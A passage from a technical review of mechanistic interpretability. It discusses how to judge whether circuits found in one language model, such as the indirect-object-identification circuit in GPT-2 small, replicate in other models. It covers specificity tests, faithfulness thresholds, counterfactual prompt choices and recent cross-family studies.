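$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

For specificity, they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

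$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The other two figures are means over models and tasks.

| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
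| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing a different task's component circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's of 1.6 and 6.9 points for component circuits and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neuron circuits.

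These results undermine the common practice of reporting a replication by comparing the effect of removing the circuit with that of removing a random set of components. Suppose removing the supposed IOI circuit from a target model lowers IOI accuracy by 60 points, and removing a random set lowers it by 5. If removing the addition circuit lowers it by 59, the researcher has probably found components that the model needs for most tasks.

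The size and make-up of the circuits explain much of the low specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, ten percent of the components is 24. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of them, so any two tasks' circuits were bound to overlap. A model with nearly all its MLP blocks set to zero will also perform poorly on most tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues never ablated MLP blocks in their tests, so the result doesn't show that a circuit made only of attention heads, like theirs, would be equally unspecific.

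The shared blocks are only part of the explanation. Li and Subramani also compared the tasks in pairs and removed only the components found in one task's circuit but not the other's, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing addition's exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the other tasks' exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more, and removing IOI's had little effect on IOI.

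Random controls are also hard to match to circuits that contain many MLP blocks. The EAP-IG circuits for addition in Llama 3.2 3B contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which left no other MLP blocks to use in a control. The necessity scores for such circuits are therefore hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by using smaller circuits or by testing heads and MLP blocks separately.

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for different tasks (0.56). A researcher who used one method on the source model and the other on the target could therefore find less agreement between the two models' IOI circuits than between the IOI and addition circuits in one model.

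IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit didn't change accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that most IOI examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. Two models could therefore share a "circuit" of recurring features that plays no part in choosing the right name.

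Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so larger models or longer tasks might behave differently. Some of the models were also not far above chance on Boolean logic, so the low necessity scores on that task are uninformative.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Researchers sometimes set a minimum faithfulness in advance. In their automatic searches, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used 95% in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small model on children's stories with only eight neurons active at a time in each MLP layer, then added neurons to a circuit until it gave the right word at least 95% of the probability the full model gave it. For a story about hungry Jack looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to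 predict "eat", and removing them cut the word's probability to a fifth. Circuits of at most 50 neurons reached the threshold on 14 of 15 other prompts.

Other studies apply their cut-offs to something else:

| Study | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | The circuit keeps at least 80% of the model's performance |
| Korznikov and colleagues | The circuit keeps at least 95% of the answer's probability |
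| Shi and colleagues | The circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level |
| Hanna and Mueller | Each feature has an estimated effect above 0.1, with no minimum for the whole circuit |
| Li and Subramani | Each component appears in at least half of the per-example circuits |

The reasons for these choices, where there are any, are mostly practical. Li and Subramani chose one half because most neuron circuits showed no reuse at stricter levels. Hanna and Mueller accepted low faithfulness because they couldn't label thousands of features by hand. Shi and colleagues offer a principled limit for their test. If 5% of random circuits contain the whole candidate circuit, those should do about as well as the candidate, so the candidate can't be expected to beat more than 95% of random circuits. But it's hard to see a reason for counting 80% faithfulness as a replication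 and not 75%.

A relative threshold uses the source model's score, and the scores of random circuits, as the standard. If $f_C$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $f_R$ is the average for random circuits of the same size and composition, then for scores between 0 and 1 the circuit's advantage over chance is

$$\frac{f_C - f_R}{1 - f_R}$$

Consider a source model and two possible targets, with invented figures:

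| Model | Circuit | Random circuits | Advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Target A | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Target B | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Under a fixed threshold of 80%, target A passes and target B fails. But random circuits already do fairly well in A, so its circuit explains less than its raw score suggests. If the target instead had to reach 80% of the source circuit's advantage over random circuits, or about 0.68, B would pass and A would fail. This seems the better result, since B's circuit is closer to the source's in how much it improves on random circuits.

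A relative threshold is too easy to meet when the source circuit is poor. If the source circuit explains 20% of its model's behaviour, a target circuit that also explains 20% matches it, but researchers have learned little about how either model does the task. They should therefore combine the relative threshold with a fixed minimum, and choose both before testing the target. It is also worth testing specificity using circuits for at least a few unrelated tasks, because random circuits can't show whether a circuit consists of general-purpose parts.

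Completeness is easier to judge by comparing the target's circuit with the full target model than by requiring the target to have the same backups as the source. Suppose that removing the target's name movers lowers the logit difference by 60% in both the full model and the circuit. The circuit passes this test, and the target has weaker backups than GPT-2 small, where the drop was only 5%. If the logit difference instead falls by 60% in the circuit but only 5% in the full model, the target has backups that the researcher hasn't found.

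## Which altered inputs the circuit must respond to

Several rules correctly complete "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". A model could choose the name that occurs only once, the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, or the name that isn't the most recent. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", all three rules give "John". A circuit that follows the wrong rule can therefore produce every right answer on this template, and two models can agree on every such prompt while following different rules.

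The rules give different results only on other inputs. If "Mary was happy" comes just before "John gave the bag to", no name occurs only once, so the rule that looks for such a name gives no answer, but the other two rules still give Mary. Researchers who claim a replication should therefore predict how the target model's answer will change when the prompt changes in a specified way. The choice of change also affects which components researchers find in the first place.

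### Two ways to alter an IOI prompt

Activation patching detects only components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and the same prompt about Joe Biden. This can find components that deal with the person's identity, but not those that detect that the person is a political leader, since they do the same thing in both runs.

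For IOI, one option is to swap the repeated name, so that Mary gives the bag. This changes the answer from Mary to John, but one name still occurs twice. Another is to substitute three unrelated names, so that Alice and Bob go to the shops and Carol gives the bag. This removes all information about the answer, because no name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John is in the prompt.

The swap can show where the model records which name occurred twice and where that name first appeared. It would miss a component that signals only that *some* name occurred twice. Substituting unrelated names affects every head that handles any of this information, which helps check that a circuit is complete but doesn't show which information each head carries.

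Zhang and Nanda compared the swap with a partial substitution, in which Alice and Bob go to the shops but John still gives the bag. They copied each head's output in GPT-2 small from the original prompt into the altered one. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the main heads they detected when they measured the effect by logit difference.

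| Class of head | Repeated name swapped | First two names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The heads' roles explain most of the difference. After the swap, both names are still in the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head can shift the name movers' attention from John back to Mary. After the substitution, restoring that head can direct their attention to the right position, but the name there is now Bob, so only restoring a head that carries Mary's name can bring back "Mary" as the output.

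The measure of success also affects which heads are detected. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" falls to about 0.0005. A negative name mover can hardly lower it further, so Zhang and Nanda detected neither of the two negative name movers using probability, but could still detect both using the logit difference.

A replication can therefore appear to fail only because the researcher altered the inputs differently in the source and the target. Suppose a researcher uses the swap on the source, GPT-2 small, but replaces the first two names in the target's prompts. Even if the target is another copy of GPT-2 small, the researcher will find three S-inhibition heads in the source and none in the target, and may conclude that the target controls its name movers in some other way.

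Using the same alteration in both models avoids that error but can still produce a false match. If the researcher replaces the first two names in both models, they will find only the heads that handle the names directly. A target model that copies names as GPT-2 small does, but chooses between them by a completely different mechanism, would look like a successful replication.

*Query Circuits* (2025) describes a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. If the altered prompt only changes the option labels from letters to numbers, the resulting circuit consists mainly of connections that match labels. Two models could share that circuit and still use different knowledge or reasoning to choose the answer.

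The choice of alteration doesn't always have such a large effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering the input to a protein model that detects repeated sequences, and tested circuits found with one alteration on the others. The choice affected the circuits' size more than their underlying mechanism. A replication could likewise find the circuit with one alteration and test it with another.

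Fixing the pairs of prompts in advance also helps. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigns each input a fixed counterfactual, so every method is tested on the same comparison. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applied the name swap to six models from four families, using single-token names. This keeps the alteration constant across models, though it doesn't correct for what the swap fails to detect.

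### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can go in two directions. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the counterfactual run, which tests sufficiency, and noising does the reverse, which tests necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The counterfactual prompt has random words in place of "Nobel Peace".

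Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour, so all are necessary. Denoising the head does not restore the answer, because the second word is still wrong. Denoising the neuron's output does, because that output was computed from the correct inputs in the clean run. A late component that passes the sufficiency test in a target model may simply carry the finished answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

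Sufficiency also depends on what the altered prompt leaves intact. After swapping a name, Zhang and Nanda restored the values that the S-inhibition heads read and recovered the whole logit difference (104%). When they instead corrupted the second name with random noise, restoring the same values recovered only 49%. The noise had also disturbed the name movers' attention, which patching the S-inhibition heads couldn't fully repair. A claim that some heads are "sufficient for IOI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the pair of prompts.

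To confirm a whole circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it at once, using prompts that vary every piece of information in the hypothesis. They prefer smaller changes for exploration. If a researcher used only the name swap for the final test, components outside the circuit would still carry the information that a name had occurred twice, so the circuit could score well without containing the parts that detect repetition.

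### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

The published three-step algorithm removes every repeated name, so it has nothing to output if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this case on GPT-2 small by adding a sentence about Mary, and the model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The error rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence was about John, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Even with both names repeated, the model still chose Mary more than three times out of four.

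In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts, inserting either "Mary was happy" or two sentences about Mary before John's action. The table shows average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
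| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | none needed |
| One extra mention of Mary | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Two extra mentions of Mary | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

With two extra mentions, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times that of the model it was supposed to explain. The circuit therefore favoured the right answer much more strongly than the model did. Counting only right answers would hide this mismatch and make the circuit appear to generalise very well.

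Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. The published circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and its duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John". The test replaces everything else with averages. This removes any signal that Mary is also repeated, so the circuit detects only John as a repeated name and suppresses it. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the isolated circuit.

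This could easily cause a false match in another model. If a researcher copies the positions from GPT-2 small's circuit and cuts off all the others, the test itself provides the target's circuit with information about which name to avoid. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that the target model chooses between the names in the same way as GPT-2 small.

Nainani and colleagues next used path patching to find circuits for the new prompts. Both circuits contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original edges. The circuit for one extra mention had 10 more edges, and the circuit for two had 20 more. These added edges carried information from the additional "Mary" tokens. By the structural standard, the edge overlaps of 92% and 85% are strong evidence of reuse.

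The new circuits match the model less well than these overlaps suggest. With one extra mention, adding edges changed the circuit's logit difference from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it, only a slight improvement. With two extra mentions, adding edges reduced the gap from 1.95 to 0.25.

The published algorithm also needs an extra step to choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that, with one extra mention, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.20 when John did. Previous token head 2.2 gave more attention to whichever name came first, so it may help make the choice, but they left the full mechanism for later work.

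A small experiment in August 2026 put the extra mention in the name of a park. In 128 matched pairs of prompts, John and Mary went either to "Mary Park" or to a park with an unrelated name, such as "Cedar Park". Accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, or about one prompt, and the average logit difference fell by 0.23. The duplicate token heads still responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to an ordinary repeated name, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

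The model can therefore detect a repeated name without suppressing it. It may treat a name differently when it belongs to a place, or the S-inhibition heads may use another cue, such as who performs the last action. The experiment measured attention without patching anything, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But it does show that "remove every repeated name" is too simple a description to predict what another model should do.

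### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small also makes occasional mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts, where the algorithm would make none. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name. Three automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

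The model's wrong answers tend to have narrow margins, so small differences between circuit and model can reverse them. This does not fully explain the gap between right and wrong answers, which remained on IOI when Zhang and colleagues compared answers the model had given with similar margins.

They then restored selected outputs that the published circuit leaves out, at 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

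Some of the missing information concerned the object that John gives. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right answer in 107 cases. The three-step algorithm doesn't involve the object, so a test that altered only names would not have revealed this influence.

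A replication can check whether each circuit reproduces its own model's mistakes, but it can't require the two models to make mistakes on the same prompts. Mistakes are so rare on IOI that the check takes thousands of prompts.

### Other wordings of the same task

If a circuit explains how a model does IOI in general, it should still work when the sentence is reworded. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this using 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the syntax, the complexity (such as three people instead of two) or the subject matter (such as single letters instead of names). For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on related variants in the same model.

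| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of the failures may be small. Others were large. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

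These results may differ from those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits transferred well despite having different edges, because the two studies altered the prompts differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the prompts' structure or content. Bayat Makou and colleagues could attribute one-way transfer to differences in circuit size, but Rai and colleagues' circuits all had the same share of edges. Their one-way transfer may instead occur because one variant uses only part of the mechanism that another needs.

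Mixing the variants before searching for a circuit doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues combined addition with the box task in Llama-3.1-8B and obtained a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. A researcher could similarly find a faithful "IOI circuit" in each of two models when each circuit is really a collection of several.

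Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find. In GPT-2 small, verb-agreement templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. The word-frequency experiments showed that low overlap alone doesn't mean the two groups work differently. But a task can have endlessly many templates, and nobody can test them all, so a claim about "the task" always goes beyond the evidence.

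The input changes that matter can also differ between models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, using 15 wordings with the names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, while in Pythia-160M they formed more groups, by wording. A comparison that used one wording in both orders would cover the main variation in GPT-2 small but miss much of the variation in Pythia-160M.

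A head that keeps its role may still receive different information. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 copies the right name whichever order the names come in. When Mary comes second, it relies on a signal that, according to an AI-generated description, marks the second item in a pair. When she comes first, it uses more general cues about sentence structure. The descriptions are only suggestive, but the signals differ whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

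### How much to require, and a set of IOI tests

Researchers could require a replicated circuit to respond correctly only within the original template, across paraphrases, or also on prompts where the algorithm predicts an error. Each requirement has a cost:

- **The original template only.** This is cheap and fair to the source study, which made no claim about other prompts. But it can't distinguish between rules that agree on the template, and a single template may be typical of one model and unusual for another.
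- **Paraphrases.** These support a broader claim, but the source circuit may fail on them in its own model. Rewording also changes the number of tokens, which makes patching harder. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) therefore separates edits that change the answer, which it uses to find circuits, from edits that preserve it, which it uses to test them.
- **Predicted errors.** These are the best way to tell algorithms apart, but they require a hypothesis precise enough to make a prediction. GPT-2 small itself departs from the published algorithm on such prompts, so requiring the target to follow it would be a mistake.

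The choice of altered inputs should depend on the claim. A claim that a circuit recurs on one template needs to be tested only on that template. To show that two models solve IOI by the same algorithm, a study should include paraphrases and at least one kind of prompt on which plausible algorithms produce different answers. The target model's responses should then match those measured in the source model, including any that the algorithm predicts incorrectly.

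The table lists tests for the John and Mary sentence. Positive numbers mean the model favours Mary. The patching results and the 99.3% come from Wang and colleagues, the extra mention from Nainani and colleagues, the unrelated names from Zhang and Nanda, and the swap from the single pair of prompts described earlier. In the last four rows, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those they produce on another sentence.

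| Test | Prediction | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gives the bag | John, by a similar margin | 3.34 becomes −3.20 |
| Reword the sentence | Mary | 99.3% right over 15 wordings |
| Use three unrelated names | Neither Mary nor John | Probability of "Mary" about 0.0005 |
| Add "Mary was happy" | Neither, as both names are repeated | 2.12 |
| Patch from "John and Mary … Mary" (name and position reversed) | John, by a similar margin | 3.55 becomes −3.16 |
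| Patch from "Mary and John … John" (only position reversed) | John, by a smaller margin | −0.99 |
| Patch from "Mary and John … Mary" (only name reversed) | Mary, by a smaller margin | 1.77 |
| Patch from a sentence with a longer opening | No change | 3.56 becomes 3.57 |

Any model that can do IOI should pass the first three tests, so passing them reveals little about how it does the task. The patches that reverse only the name or only the position are more informative, because a model that relied mainly on the name would give the opposite answers to one that relied mainly on the position. If a target model had no preference between the names on the prompt with the extra mention of Mary, it would fit the published algorithm better than GPT-2 small does, but it would not have replicated GPT-2 small's behavior.

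## What published attempts across model families found

Published attempts to replicate circuits across model families have been much less strict than the tests described so far, and their results are mixed. Four recent studies cover in-context patterns, number comparison, the choice between a known fact and a false statement, and how widely circuits spread across attention heads. Their conclusions depend heavily on how narrowly each study defined the circuit and on whether its method could have found that circuit in the target model.

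### Patterns within patterns

The clearest success concerns a more capable kind of induction head. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave models long sequences made from a few fixed chunks of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in shuffled order. An ordinary induction head copies whatever followed an earlier "c", which isn't enough for this task because "a" follows "c" in one chunk and "b" follows it in another. In a harder version, the chunks form larger repeating chunks.

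The source models were three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Saanum and colleagues found induction heads in the models' later layers that learned, over the course of a prompt, to attend to tokens from the right kind of chunk. They proposed that "context matching heads" in earlier layers supply information about which chunk the current token is in.

To find context matching heads, they trained a linear probe on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. For several heads, the probe was over 90% accurate. Zeroing every head whose probe scored above 85% made the models' predictions much less accurate, and their induction heads chose the right chunk less often. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads with low probe scores did much less damage.

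They also ablated a single context matching head, 13.4, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it could hardly pick out those from the right chunk. This is good evidence that the two heads are connected.

Saanum and colleagues repeated part of the study in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 is in the same family as the source models, so only the other three test replication across families. All four models had induction heads that adapted to the chunks and heads whose outputs revealed the chunk type. In all four, ablating the context-matching heads did more harm than ablating random ones.

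However, the role is loosely defined. A probe can read the chunk type from a head that only passes the information along, and zeroing all such heads at once doesn't show which ones the induction heads use. For the new families, Saanum and colleagues describe only group ablations, not the single-head test, so the connection between the two kinds of head is unconfirmed in those families.

### Which number is larger

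Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for one or two heads that produce the answer when a model compares two numbers. Their prompts had the form "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and swapping the numbers changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Each of the six models answered at least 98% of 1,000 prompts correctly.

The researchers scored each attention head by patching its activation at the last token from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to identify the layer where the "Yes" and "No" prompts separate into two groups.

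| Model | Layers | Leading head (score) | Next head (score) | Groups separate before the leading head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 (0.317) | 17.11 (0.277) | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 (0.371) | 24.7 (0.204) | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 (0.332) | 23.0 (0.168) | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 (0.217) | 20.1 (0.126) | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 (0.232) | 13.21 (0.090) | Yes, from layer 13 |
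| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 (0.083) | 38.14 (0.070) | Partly, from layer 18 |

In the four Qwen models, the leading heads sit 61% to 67% of the way through the network, and the two groups of prompts separate just after them. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding or subtracting the main direction of a leading head's output shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion to the amount and often reversed its answer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads write the "greater than" signal. In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already present before the leading heads, so they conclude that those heads only pass it on.

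They also report that no head stood out sharply in Llama or Gemma, so they didn't trace connections in those models. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's leading head, 15.4, scored 2.6 times as high as the next one, compared with only 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B, so it would have been a reasonable place to start tracing.

The wiring within the Qwen family is also less consistent than the paper suggests. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds both leading heads, with path patching effects of 0.149 and 0.104. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 does the same, with effects of 0.246 and 0.153. But the strongest edge listed for Qwen3-4B has an effect of only 0.019. The strongest for Qwen2.5-7B has an effect of 0.062, and it connects two heads, neither of which is the leading one.

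It's also unclear whether the Qwen heads do the comparing. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that ask for the larger of two numbers. It found that a head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, and that MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two. After layer 15, a single direction in the residual stream controls which number the model picks.

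The leading head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18, and they tested it only at the last token. If both kinds of prompt use the same mechanism, that head moves a finished answer to the last token. Llama's leading head would then do much the same thing, and the two families would differ mainly in the layer at which the answer reaches that token.

### A known fact against a false statement

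*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. That study's prompts make a false statement and then repeat it without the last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. They found a few heads that largely determine which of the two answers the model gives. To test these heads, they multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer, usually by five.

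Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, boosting two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. These heads lower the score of the false answer rather than raise the score of the factual one.

Ortu and colleagues had described their prompts as ones that each model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia met that condition. The main findings still held when they rebuilt the sets with a separate filter for each model. Without such a filter, two models' circuits could appear to differ only because each model gets different facts right.

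In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, only one head strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama's heads are less specialised or the logit lens fails to find the specialised ones.

Even in GPT-2 small, the results depended on the prompt:

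- **Opening word.** With "Review" in place of "Redefine", boosting the heads produced 31% factual answers. With "Validate", it produced 50%.
- **Question form.** When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the model gave the fact about half the time without any intervention. Boosting the heads raised this to 94% of the prompts that still received one of the two answers. But about a third of the prompts now received neither, so the share of all prompts was 64%.
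- **Subject.** Boosting made facts the more common answer in only three subject areas, including cars and computers. Cars and computers made up over half of the prompts, and many of their product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the same work and measured how much it matters whether a prompt's subject contains the answer. When they boosted the heads tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of prompts whose subject contained it and 23% of the others. Boosting random heads in the same layers had no such effect at moderate strengths.

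They also replaced the false statement with a true one and boosted the heads to ten times their strength. GPT-2 small then repeated the true statement less than 70% of the time. Boosting heads that suppress only falsehoods should not have done this, so the heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true. Anyone who searched Llama for heads that specifically suppress falsehoods would therefore be looking for a role the original heads don't have.

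### Whether the design of attention explains the difference

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) offers an explanation of why some families have a few dominant heads and others don't. In standard attention, each head computes its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, known as a KV head. Pythia uses standard attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, with six or seven query heads per KV head in the models tested.

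Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. The table gives the counts for each family's small, medium and large model. The factual recall row uses facts that every model in the family could recall.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
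| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B on factual recall, the paper's text gives eight ablations where its table gives one.

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. But the two columns count different things, because ablating one KV head in Qwen disables every query head that shares it. For IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one ablation disables 6 of 336 query heads, or 1.8%. Pythia-1.4B needed two of its 384 heads, or 0.5%, so by this measure its circuit is more concentrated. The difference in factual recall is too large for shared KV heads to explain, since Pythia-1.4B needed 50 heads, or 13%. However, Venkatesh gave the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen models questions to answer, and Dotsinski and colleagues' results show how much such a change can matter.

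The Qwen bottleneck's location in layer 0 is another reason for caution. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 is the most important head for both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for these two tasks share one KV head in layer 0. Damaging these heads may disrupt the model's basic processing of its input rather than a circuit for either task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating all 16 heads in layer 0 of another model raised its general prediction loss from 1.7 to 4.0.

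Venkatesh's control was a random head from the middle layers, which can't rule out that other heads in the same layer would have a similar effect. Random heads from the same layer are a better control, though an imperfect one in the earliest layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated five selected heads in OLMo 1B while the model continued sequences such as the days of the week. Accuracy fell by 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same early layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

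Grouped-query attention also can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 uses it too (*Focusing on Language*, 2025), but Bhardia and colleagues and Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable bottleneck in Llama models. Both teams intervened on individual query heads, though, and might have found one if they had ablated whole KV heads. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect.

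### Grading the attempts

| Attempt | Structural | Functional | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saanum and colleagues, Qwen2.5 to three other families | Wiring not tested | Met, with loosely defined roles | Plausible but not tested |
| Bhardia and colleagues, among Qwen models | Similar depth, but matching edges in only two of four | Mostly met | Not tested |
| Bhardia and colleagues, Qwen to Llama and Gemma | No match in how localised the signal is, edges not tested | Undecided | Undecided |
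| Dotsinski and colleagues, GPT-2 small to Pythia 6.9B | Wiring not tested | Met for the effect of boosting a few heads | Doubtful, as the original account was partly wrong |
| Dotsinski and colleagues, GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B | Wiring not tested | Not met for the heads tested | Undecided |
| Venkatesh, Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Concentration differs, but the counts aren't comparable | Not tested, as no roles were assigned | Not tested |

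The evidence in the algorithmic column is weak for every study because none of them changed an intermediate variable in both models and compared the results. Whether a circuit counts as replicated also depends on how finely the researchers describe it. For IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia, for example, the same three steps appear in both models, but the Congruity score is low.

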